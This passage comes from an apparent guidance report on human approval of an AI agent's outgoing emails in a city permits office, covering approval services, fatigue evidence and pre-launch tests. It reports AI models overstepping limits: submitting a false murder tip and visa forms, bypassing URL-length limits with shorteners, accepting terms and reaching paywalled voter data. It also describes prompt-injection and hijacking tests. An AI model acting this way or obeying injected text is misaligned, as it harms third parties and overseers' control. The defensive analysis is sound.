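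Halloran's registry entry requires approval only for sending an email and for attaching or sharing a file. It should also require approval for a status change, which can pause a deadline and trigger an email to the applicant. A clerk can approve the new status together with the reply about the same missing plan, so the agent's 1,600 actions a night would lead to at most 400 decisions, one for each message.

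### Forms that Claude models submitted on real websites

Some of the best evidence on unapproved sending comes from the AI developer Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). The report describes cases in which the company's Claude models acted on real websites in ways it had not intended, including sites belonging to federal, state and local agencies in the US. One of the report's four categories is submitting a sensitive form on a real site.

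In the case with the most public detail, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The sender of the tip claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

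Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, personal details, purchases and destructive submissions, but not ordinary forms. The model left the name and contact fields blank, so it arguably kept to every rule, yet it still gave the police false information about a murder. Whoever wrote the instructions had tried to list the dangerous actions and missed one. Requiring approval for every form would have covered this case without anyone having to foresee it.

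Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic found the tip by reviewing old records, as Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* reports. Logs are valuable to investigators, but they can protect people only after someone reads them.

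Explicit instructions to stop were not enough either. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it wrongly expected the button to lead to one more confirmation page, Search Engine Journal reports. A stronger instruction to stop might not have corrected that mistake. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

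The US State Department received some of the forms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) counts 20 visa applications submitted on the department's website during tests, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when they came to light.

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. That is the company's judgement of its own models, and in Philadelphia the impact was minimal partly because of the spam filter. The cases come from tests and internal use, and Anthropic runs some of its tests hundreds or thousands of times, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. We therefore can't use them to estimate an error rate for an agent that answers permit questions.

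They are better evidence about how such errors happen. According to Anderson (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude gets around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely, but even though it knows the models best, it isn't relying on training alone. It has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work.

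### Why sending and sharing should wait

An agency cannot undo a disclosure. If the permits agent emails a neighbour's site plan to a contractor, the office can ask the contractor to delete it but cannot check that no copy remains. Changing a file's permissions back might not help either, because someone may have downloaded the file in the meantime.

This reason is weaker for internal messages. If the agent tells Bielak that 12 messages need attention, and Bielak is already allowed to read all 12, it discloses nothing. But a message isn't safe to send just because it is internal. In its guidance on agents that have their own user identities, Microsoft warns that such an agent may have access to content that some participants in a conversation aren't authorised to see. Unless guardrails prevent it, anyone who can interact with the agent may receive answers based on everything it can read.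 An internal message should therefore go out automatically only to named staff who can already open every file it might draw on. It should not go automatically to a mailing list, which may include a contractor everyone has forgotten.

A fixed-text acknowledgement, such as "We have received your message and will reply within five working days", discloses almost nothing, so the reason for requiring a person's approval is weak here. This exception doesn't apply if the message includes the applicant's file number or the name of the clerk on the case, because its text is then no longer fixed.

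Recipients also treat a message from the agency as official. An applicant who reads "you do not need a drainage plan" may pour concrete the next morning. The applicant can't tell that a model guessed, and might rely on the email even if they could, because it came from the permits office. A correction a week later would come too late, whether or not the city is legally bound by what it wrote.

Labelling the agent's messages may make colleagues more sceptical, but they may still be less careful with internal mail than with mail from strangers. A hijacked agent could exploit that trust by sending a clerk a harmful link. Automatic internal messages should therefore be plain text without links or attachments.

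Staff can check the wording of an acknowledgement once, before launch, but they also need to make sure it stays true whatever the agent has misread. "We have received your message" is true of every message, whereas "We have received your complete application" depends on someone's judgement about the file and might start a legal deadline.

The third reason is that an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can use the agent's outgoing channel to take data out. This is the most important reason because good performance doesn't weaken it. After 10,000 correct replies, the office knows that the agent handles ordinary mail well but has learned little about how it would handle an email designed to mislead it.

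An outside attacker can't usually read a message to Bielak. The risk returns if Bielak's mail forwards automatically to another address, or if another agent reads the mailbox. A reply chosen from several fixed texts can't include a site plan, but the choice of text can still reveal information. If one of the texts is "your file is with the enforcement team", a stranger who quotes a neighbour's file number would learn whether the neighbour is under investigation.

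The main argument against this default is that a reply the agent drafts at 2 a.m. must wait perhaps six hours for a clerk to arrive, and that clerks who face hundreds of drafts may begin to approve them without reading them. Public bodies also send huge numbers of automatic notices already, and people, too, send emails to the wrong address.

The delay is tolerable in a permits office, which didn't answer mail at night before it had an agent. The comparison with automatic notices supports a narrow exception more than a general one, because staff can test in advance the code that sets the wording and recipients in conventional software. Conventional software is also the better choice for warnings that must go out within minutes, such as one about a burst water main.

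The permits office could therefore auto-approve plain-text alerts to named staff and one acknowledgement. A program rather than the model should insert the acknowledgement's text, address it to the sender and allow only one for each incoming message. Since the model would then contribute nothing, the mail system's ordinary automatic reply could be used instead. Halloran should record any exception in the registry with an expiry date, like the rest of the agent's access.

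### Sending actions that are easily missed

The six agencies recommend review or approval where an error would have serious consequences, as with system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress" (traffic that leaves the organisation's network). Read literally, the last example would stop the permits agent altogether, because every request to a model on a supplier's servers leaves the network. A workable version is to approve a short list of destinations in advance and hold for approval any traffic that goes to a new destination or is addressed to a person.

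This catches actions that nobody would call sending. Some don't even leave a trace in the mail log:

- **Comments that notify others.** A comment on a shared document may go by email to everyone who follows the document, including a consultant who worked on it last year. Deleting the comment doesn't delete those emails.
- **Changed link permissions.** If an agent changes a file's setting from "named people" to "anyone with the link", no message goes out, but a link in an old email may now open the file for whoever has it.
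- **Shared-calendar entries.** An entry titled "Enforcement visit, 14 Alder Street" is visible to everybody who can see the calendar, even if the agent invites no one.
- **Web requests.** A search query can leak private data just as a web address can. An agent that looks up an applicant's name has told the search company about the applicant.
- **Messages to another agent.** The receiving agent may be able to email the public, as the notices agent would.
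- **Accepting terms.** ITmedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 agreed to a website's data-use terms itself in order to reach the data it needed. In an agency, that click might commit the office to conditions that no official has read.

Web requests need particular care because controls on them are easy to get wrong. Anthropic limits the length of addresses in some of its fetch tools, partly to block injection attacks. Search Engine Journal reports that several models, including Claude Opus 5, got around the limit with free URL shorteners. These services replace a long address with a short one that redirects to it, so the tool is given only the short one. The shortening service also receives everything in the long address. A list of permitted destinations that excluded URL shorteners would have been a better control.

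An agent's request can cause trouble for an agency even when it leaks nothing. In The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*, Anthropic confirms that Claude requested an access token unprompted and collected vote counts that the state of Georgia keeps behind a paywall. Despite the headline, the counts were aggregates, and Anthropic says that Claude reached no individual voter's record and changed nothing. Still, the company had to notify the state and the White House. Reading is low-risk only in systems that the agency has authorised the agent to use, which don't include other people's websites.

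Handoffs between agents can be hidden in a similar way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise strict boundaries and controls on what one agent passes to another. The permits office can treat every handoff as sending unless the second agent has no outgoing channel. Staff can also share too much with an agent without realising it. Microsoft warns that an agent may use a file one person uploaded, or an email one person forwarded, when it later answers somebody else.

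To find hidden channels, the administrator can create a test file for an invented applicant whose email address belongs to the office. The administrator then performs each permitted action on the file from the agent's account and checks which emails arrive and what the public can now open. The test takes an afternoon and should catch the automatic email about a status change. It won't catch data in web addresses, so the administrator also has to read the network log.

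### Approving an agent and approving its actions

Many organisations sort agents by risk and let the low-risk ones through without review. Microsoft (2026) presented its internal version of this in April, in slides for a conference. The company assesses an agent's data, compliance, security, identity, responsible use of AI, and actions. Under actions, it considers whether the agent reads or writes, whether it acts outside Microsoft's own cloud environment, and how autonomous it is. The assessment leads to one of four results:

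| Colour | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|
| Green | Microsoft approves it automatically |
| Yellow | Microsoft publishes it while the review continues |
| Amber | Microsoft publishes it only after review and approval |
| Red | It needs a high-risk exception |

The grid governs publishing an agent, which makes it available for use, but not each action the agent takes afterwards. If the permits agent passed an amber review in October, it could start work, but the review would not settle whether any of its 400 replies a night should wait for a clerk. An agency that borrows the grid should be careful with the term "auto-approve", which in Microsoft's slides applies to the agent as a whole.

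Microsoft has about 200,000 employees and more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents. Fully reviewing every one would be impractical, so it has a good reason to let some agents through. The invented city has 18 agents and can review them all. It should probably leave out yellow as well, because an agent would be working on real applications while reviewers were still deciding whether to allow it.

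Risk tiers can also apply to individual actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several AI agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and several agents plus a person approve high-stakes ones. This uses staff time better than sending everything to a clerk. The permits office's default is stricter than the agencies' advice, which would require a person to approve high-impact outputs, and these need not include every email.

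The middle tier is risky for outgoing mail, though. A second agent that checks a reply usually has to read the email that prompted it, so injected text that fooled the first agent may also fool the second, especially if both run on the same model. The lowest tier is risky because harm is hard to predict from how a message looks. "No, you don't need a permit for that" is short, polite and routine, but could lead someone to build an illegal extension.

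Tiers work better when a program sorts messages by properties it can check exactly, such as whether the recipient is on a fixed list, whether the wording matches an approved text and whether there is an attachment. Messages that pass those checks are much like the two exceptions in the permits office. The two approaches still differ on types of action that nobody has classified. If the test is whether an action looks dangerous, an unclassified one may go ahead, as the police form did, whereas a default of no auto-approval makes it wait for a person.

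### Approval defaults in current products

An agency can't assume that the product it buys will hold outgoing messages for a person's approval. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, provides identity, policy and monitoring, but Microsoft states that it does not enforce what agents do while they run. Microsoft's guidance on how these agents access and share content, written for a preview in May 2026, does not specify whether an agent must wait by default before sending an email or sharing a file.

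The guidance mentions human approval in connection with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, whose templates include steps that involve a person. These templates help builders who use them, but they don't impose human approval on every agent. Microsoft also says that its own agents attempt to check access at runtime. This check establishes whether an agent may use a file, but it doesn't require a person to approve the resulting email before it is sent. Microsoft expects other companies that supply agents to follow its guidance, and an agency's IT staff can block agents that don't support the required controls.

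Other suppliers reportedly recommend or require stricter controls on particular channels. According to Centrum.cz, Google's agentic browsing needs the user's confirmation before it sends a message or form, and OpenAI advises developers to run agents in isolated environments that can contact only approved addresses. A news report is weak evidence of a product's current settings, so an agency should get the defaults from the supplier in writing.

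Confirmation by the user also depends on someone being there to answer, and nobody is when the permits agent runs at 2 a.m. The product might then hold the action, cancel it or let it through after a time limit, and the office should ask the supplier which it does. It should also ask which actions count as sending, who can turn on auto-approval, and whether a software update can change the setting. If the product ever treats an unanswered request as approved, the office should not connect it to the office's mail.

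## Designing an approval step that people can use well

Engineers know how to make sure that the email an office sends is the one a clerk approved. Keeping the clerk attentive is harder, because people who answer many approval requests a day tend to stop reading them. The permits office's approval step has to do both.

### From proposal to sent email

Suppose that at 2.10 a.m. the agent drafts an email telling the applicant on file 4471 that the drainage plan is missing, and proposes changing the file's status to "awaiting documents". A sound approval step would then work like this:

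1. **Proposal.** The agent submits the draft and the status change to an approval service, a separate program with its own account. The agent can submit proposals there but can't approve or alter them.
2. **Freezing.** The service copies the recipients, subject, text, attachments and status change into a record that the agent can't edit. From that record it calculates a digest, a short code that comes out differently if any part of the record changes.
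3. **Review.** A qualified clerk sees the frozen record on a screen that the service generates.
4. **Decision.** The clerk approves or rejects the proposal, and the service logs the clerk's name, the time, the decision and the digest.
5. **Release.** If the clerk approves, the service issues a permission that works once, for that digest only. The mail system checks it and sends the stored copy, never a fresh one from the agent. The permit database makes the same check before it changes the status.

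Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built and tested a system of this kind in *Approve What, Exactly?* They argue that an approval adds protection only if someone who controls the agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that then runs. A clerk's reply of "approved" in the shared mailbox would fail that test, because the agent reads the mailbox and strangers can write to it. In four of the eight agent toolkits where they could measure this, the action that ran could differ from the one approved.

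Payment systems faced the same problem earlier. Under European rules for remote payments, the code that approves a payment applies to one amount and one payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. Without such a link, two people can approve a payment on screen while the file that goes to the bank doesn't match what they saw, as Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe in *Provable Authority*. Their company, ChainIT, sells a payment system that ties each approval to a digest and a single-use credential. Approval of an email also needs to be tied to its exact content, because the email can change between the screen and the outbox.

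### What should cancel an approval

If the clerk's approval covered only "the reply on file 4471", the agent could still change the reply. The approval therefore has to cover each part that could do harm:

- **Recipients.** A correct letter becomes a leak if it goes to the wrong person. The service should replace a mailing list with the individual addresses on it, since somebody may join the list after the clerk has looked.
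- **Text.** Deleting "not" from "you do not need a permit" reverses the advice.
- **Attachments.** The digest should cover the contents of each attached file. A file name or a link isn't enough, because somebody can replace the document behind it.

If any of these changes, the approval lapses and a clerk must review it again. A clerk who corrects the draft creates a new frozen record and approves that version. If the agent rewrites the draft, the new version goes back into the queue.

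An email can also become wrong after it is drafted, even if nobody changes its text. For example, the agent may draft an email at 2 a.m. saying that the drainage plan is missing, and the applicant may send the plan at 6 a.m. Before sending the email, the service should check whether a new message has arrived or the file's status has changed and, if so, return the draft to a clerk.

Time limits protect against changes that the software doesn't check for. The permits office could let an unreviewed draft expire at the end of the next working day and an unused approval expire after ten minutes (both limits are invented). Making each approval valid for only one use prevents an automatic retry from sending the applicant a second copy if the connection drops just as the email leaves.

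### What the approver sees

The screen should let a clerk judge the email without opening four other programs:

| What the screen shows | For file 4471 | Why the clerk needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Final content | The email exactly as the applicant will receive it, and the new file status | The clerk judges what will go out |
| Recipients | The applicant and an architect, both marked as outside the city, along with any hidden copies | An extra address is easy to miss |
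| Data included | The applicant's name, the site address and the list of missing documents, with the file each came from | Details from another file suggest a leak |
| What prompted the action | The applicant's whole email, with any hidden text made visible | The clerk can see what the applicant asked, and may spot an injected instruction |
| What staff can't undo | Nobody can recall the email, and the status change pauses the legal deadline | The clerk knows where to slow down |

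The list of data is the hardest part to produce. The service can compare the draft with the files the agent opened, but it will miss details the agent reworded.

An agent's own summary can't replace any of this, because if an injected instruction has misled the agent, the same misled model writes the summary. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. In one case, an agent that had to email a report to its user's boss also blind-copied another address and left that out of its description. All 15 models accepted the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw a screen generated from the email itself. Across the whole test, this kind of screen raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No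 people took part, so the figures don't show how often a clerk would notice an attack.

The agent's reasoning has the same weakness. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. The office can leave the summary off the screen or put it below the email in a box labelled "written by the agent, unchecked".

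Many current products show far less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, found that most approval prompts contain only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that an uninformative prompt contributed to 31 of them. In the permits office, the equivalent would be a box that reads "Send reply to applicant?" above two buttons.

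The choice of buttons matters too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' requests. They recommend showing more clearly which actions people can reverse, and separating a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. A clerk might reject an email because it names the wrong document, or because the agent shouldn't be answering questions about boundary disputes at all. If the only button is "reject", the agent may draft another reply about a boundary dispute the next night. A "stop doing this" button could send the problem to Halloran, who can change the agent's task.

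### Who may approve

The approver should be someone who could properly have sent the email themselves. They need the legal authority to send it, permission to see everything in it and enough knowledge to tell when it is wrong. A temporary receptionist can check the spelling of a reply about drainage plans but probably can't tell whether a small garage needs one.

The service should use these conditions to assign drafts. Okafor has access to only 380 of the 900 open files, so a draft about any of the other 520 should go to somebody else, because the approval screen would disclose the file to Okafor.

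Approvers also need training in how the agent tends to fail. IMDA gives the example of agents referring to outdated policies. Clerks in the permits office could practise on old drafts, including some that cite last year's drainage rules.

The service must verify that the clerk, not a program, made the decision. An agent running on Okafor's computer under Okafor's account might be able to press "approve". Requiring confirmation on a separate phone would prevent this, but in Kodathala and colleagues' experiments a second device added no measurable protection beyond a trustworthy screen on the same computer. The office could require phone confirmation only on computers where staff run their own agents.

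### When nobody is on duty

For each type of action, the office should decide in advance whether the service will queue, escalate or drop it when no clerk is available to approve it.

Queuing suits nearly everything in a permits office. The draft waits until a clerk arrives at 8.30 a.m.

Escalation is for matters that can't wait. If a resident writes at 2.40 a.m. that an excavation has undermined the wall next door, the agent can send one of its pre-approved internal alerts to the city's duty officer, who phones the resident. The duty officer may be an engineer who doesn't know permit law, so they shouldn't approve a reply about the permit. If the duty officer doesn't respond within 15 minutes, the service alerts a second person. The service shouldn't wake people for routine drafts, or they will soon start to ignore its alerts.

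Some actions held overnight for approval will be useless by morning, such as an invitation to a 7 a.m. inspection. The service should drop these actions, log them and put them on the clerks' morning list in case someone needs to ring the applicant.

In all these cases, a draft that nobody has reviewed may expire, but the agent must not treat silence as approval and send it. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts something new for which the organisation has no approval policy. The office should test this by leaving a harmless draft unanswered past every time limit and checking that it never reaches the recipient.

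### How much work approval takes

The agent drafts replies to 240 of the day's 400 messages. The others need no answer or go straight to a clerk. If a clerk spends 90 seconds on each draft, review takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours. That is most of one person's working day, and few managers would keep paying for it once the agent seemed reliable. (All of these figures are invented.)

Suppose 160 of the 240 are fixed-text acknowledgements, which the office leaves to ordinary software. The remaining 80 take two hours, which two clerks can split before their counter opens.

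Some errors will still get through. If 2% of the 80 drafts are faulty, clerks see 1.6 faulty drafts a day. If they catch 80% of those, the office sends 0.32 faulty replies a day, or about one every three days. The result depends heavily on how many faults the clerks catch:

| Share of faulty drafts caught | Faulty replies sent per day | Over five days |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 4 |
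| 14% | 1.38 | 6.9 |

The 90 seconds may be optimistic. Hospitals have for several years used AI to draft replies to patients, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of the practice from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Many felt the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. Permit questions are probably simpler than medical ones, but if each draft took three minutes, the two hours would become four.

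The office can also avoid drafting replies that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and staff had to deal with the unwanted text. A permits agent that drafts a reply to every "thank you" would waste clerks' attention too.

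### Evidence on approval fatigue and automation bias

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), defines automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable in the past. An agent whose drafts are right 98% of the time encourages both.

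In the largest recent data set, users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. In the permits office, even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the drafts.

Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If permits clerks became less vigilant in the same way, the last drafts in a queue of 80 would get almost no scrutiny.

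Clerks may do better than the testers, who were working on somebody else's project with nothing of their own at stake and were reading commands, which are harder to read than letters. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But the decline within a session is hard to dismiss, and it suggests limiting each clerk to perhaps 20 drafts before a break or other work.

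Fatigue can't explain everything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The study compared three arrangements:

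| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions that people approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model reviews first and refers doubtful actions to a person | 10 | 46% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 on average | 67% |

The reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The session took about 11 minutes, too short for anyone to become very tired. People seem to have approved actions that looked helpful. Most approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, for example. Some of these actions were harmless, and no real money or messages were involved. But someone who has just seen a helpful suggestion may not ask whether it was part of the job, which is a good reason to put the applicant's question beside the draft on the approver's screen.

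People also switch approval off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had set the agent to approve everything automatically to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Clerks in the permits office shouldn't have access to that setting.

Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong far more often than a usable product's would be, so the percentages don't carry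 over to an office. The effect probably does, which implies that experienced clerks will also miss errors in a confident draft.

An office can check whether this is happening to its own clerks. IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an action, how quickly they decide, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A clerk who approves two-page letters in four seconds isn't reading them. Rejection rates are harder to interpret, because the office doesn't know how many drafts were faulty. If clerks reject 16 drafts in a month, they may have caught 80% of 20 faulty ones or half of 32.

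Planted drafts can measure how often clerks catch errors. The service adds two faulty drafts a day to the queue, and nothing is sent if a clerk approves one. If clerks catch 32 of the 40 planted over 20 working days, their measured catch rate is 80%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Staff should know about the tests. A low catch rate usually means that the queue is too long, so Halloran should shorten it before blaming the clerks.

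Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a settled preference. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence for giving the agent more authority.

### Must a person always be involved?

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two federal officials disagreed about how closely people should supervise AI tools (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said that a human has "always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), doubted that agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would have AI tools "do the work, and then report back to us", with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

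Phogat's rule makes most sense where a mistake can't be undone. CBP holds personal and law-enforcement information that must not leave its networks, and a monitoring system that reports a leak even a minute later is too late to prevent it. Approval also makes a specific official accountable for each action before it happens. If an agency has too few people to check an agent's work, it can give the agent less work, since a staff shortage doesn't make an unchecked letter any safer for the person who receives it.

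Rojas can reply that requiring approval for everything would defeat the purpose of approval. The permits agent takes 1,600 actions a night. Approving them at even ten seconds each would take almost four and a half hours, and the evidence on fatigue suggests that most of those approvals would be worthless. They would also mislead auditors, who would find a person's name beside every action. Narrow permissions work at 2 a.m. without anyone's attention. IMDA agrees that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Dave Erickson of Elastic likewise told MeriTalk that some decisions that follow fixed rules may need no person at all, and that agencies won't have enough people to watch every agent, a gap that Elastic's monitoring software would fill.

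Neither official is reported to have given figures or distinguished between types of action, and doing so narrows their disagreement. Rojas's approach suits the reading, drafting and note-taking that the permits agent already does without approval. Phogat's approach suits the 80 emails, and two hours a day is a manageable amount of time to spend on them.

Reading every draft could become impractical at higher volumes. A city ten times the size would have 800 drafts a day, which would take 20 hours to review, or about three full-time clerks. It would have to pay for those clerks, let the agent answer fewer kinds of message, or find a substitute for reading every draft.

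### Substitutes for approving each message

A second model that checks commands is the most promising substitute for human approval. In Anthropic's experiment, this automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did no worse as sessions grew longer. The human testers caught only six that it missed. After improvements, the check still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to defeat it. Anthropic makes the check, and these results cover only commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

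Some people who rely on automated checks still review certain work themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses the automated check for all coding work but personally reviews each item that affects other teams. The permits office makes a similar exception for outgoing email.

The office could use a second model to screen replies before they reach the clerks. Yan's results suggest that a warning alone would achieve little, since people approved almost half of what the model had referred to them. When the model flags a reply, the office should instead remove the "approve" button so that the clerk has to write a new one. The office also needs control over the rules that the model applies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often force users to choose between a stream of requests and a model reviewer over which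 they have little or no control.

Sampling saves the most time but is the least effective way to prevent harm. If clerks read 8 of the 80 drafts and the rest go out unread, review takes 12 minutes, but the office sends almost 1.5 faulty replies a day instead of 0.32. A single email from an attacker would have a 90% chance of escaping the sample. Sampling is useful for estimating how often something goes wrong, so it suits the internal notes that the agent already writes without approval.

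Delayed sending holds each email for a set time, such as two hours, and treats silence as consent by sending it unless somebody objects. At night the delay would run out before anyone arrived, and during the day a busy clerk might not check the queue in time. A short delay after approval is still useful. Ten minutes would let a clerk cancel an email approved by mistake, provided the approval stays valid for that long.

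A button that approves all 80 drafts at once would replace two hours of reading with a single click. But if 30 applicants need the same reminder about the same missing form, a clerk can review them as a batch by reading the wording once and then checking a table of names, addresses and file numbers. At 90 seconds for the text and ten seconds for each row, this takes six and a half minutes instead of 45. The approval should cover the wording and every row in the table. If an applicant's details change before sending, the service should remove that applicant from the batch and return the reminder to a clerk.

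## Testing an agent before launch and widening its authority by stages

Before the permits agent works on real applications, someone should try to break each control on its access and its outgoing mail. Even if every control holds, the agent shouldn't get its full authority on the first day, because tests cover only what the testers thought of.

### Acceptance tests

The administrator can run the tests on a copy of the mailbox and database filled with invented applicants' records. The administrator should then rerun a few of them on test files in the live system, where the settings may differ.

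| What to test | How to test it | Pass condition | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request outside the agent's scope | From the agent's account, request a closed file and try to set an open test file to "refused" | The database rejects both requests and changes nothing | The database's own log, including a permitted request that succeeded minutes earlier |
| An instruction planted in an incoming message | Send the mailbox an email that tells the agent to forward a neighbour's file | No email leaves the office | The planted message, the agent's tool calls and the mail server's outgoing log |
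| A draft altered after approval | Approve a draft, then change a word, a recipient or an attachment and try to send it | Nothing goes out until a clerk approves the new version | The digests of both versions, the rejection and the outgoing log |
| An expired token | Use the same token one minute before it expires and one minute after | The first request succeeds and the second fails | The token's expiry time and the database's log of both requests |
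| The trail behind each action | Pick 20 of the agent's actions at random from the mailbox and database logs | Staff can name the agent, its owner on that date and, for each sent email, the clerk who approved it | The log entries, the approval records and the registry's history |

Testing that an agent is refused a closed file proves little unless a similar request for a permitted file succeeds. If the database is down, it won't return the closed file either, and the test will appear to pass.

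The planted instruction needs two tests. If the model ignores the instruction in the first, no email is sent, so the test doesn't show whether the mail system would have blocked one. For the second test, the administrator should replace the model with a short script that tries to send the file directly, as a fully hijacked model would. Dantuluri and Sundi also assumed a fully hijacked model when they tested delegation.

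In the last test, staff start from the mailbox and database logs. The agent's own log may have gaps, and staff who started from it would never find the missing actions.

An auditor should choose some of the test cases, watch at least one test, and ask which tests the agent failed and what the office changed afterwards. If the agent never failed, the tests were probably too easy. Each test result should include the date, the model version and the permission settings in force.

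These tests don't show whether the agent does permit work well. In the FedScoop opinion piece *AI agents are ready to act. Is government ready to let them?*, Mike Hurt of the software company ServiceNow recommends testing agents with incomplete records and conflicting instructions, and having the employees who handle such cases help design the tests. A permits clerk might write a test email that quotes two file numbers, or leave last year's drainage rules in the reference folder beside this year's. The agent passes if it stops and refers the case to a named person who has time to deal with it. Hurt's company sells software for running agents, but this advice costs little to follow.

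### US government hijacking tests

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published tests of agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The agent in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* ran on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task, but the data it reads for that task contains a harmful instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

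The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on other tasks they had set aside, so the result doesn't just reflect attacks tailored to a few examples. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not designed them for.

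The 81% figure is out of date, because the model is two years old and its successors resist such attacks much better. The gap between the two figures still matters to buyers, because the model was the same in both cases and only the attackers' effort changed. If a supplier quotes a low success rate for published attacks, the permits office should ask whether anyone has tried to write new ones for that product.

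CAISI also looked separately at five harmful tasks, ranging from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% of the time within 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder to trigger than others, which the average hides. The permits office should worry more about a 5% chance that the agent emails out a site plan than about a 50% chance that it misfiles a note.

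### Hijacking rates in 2026

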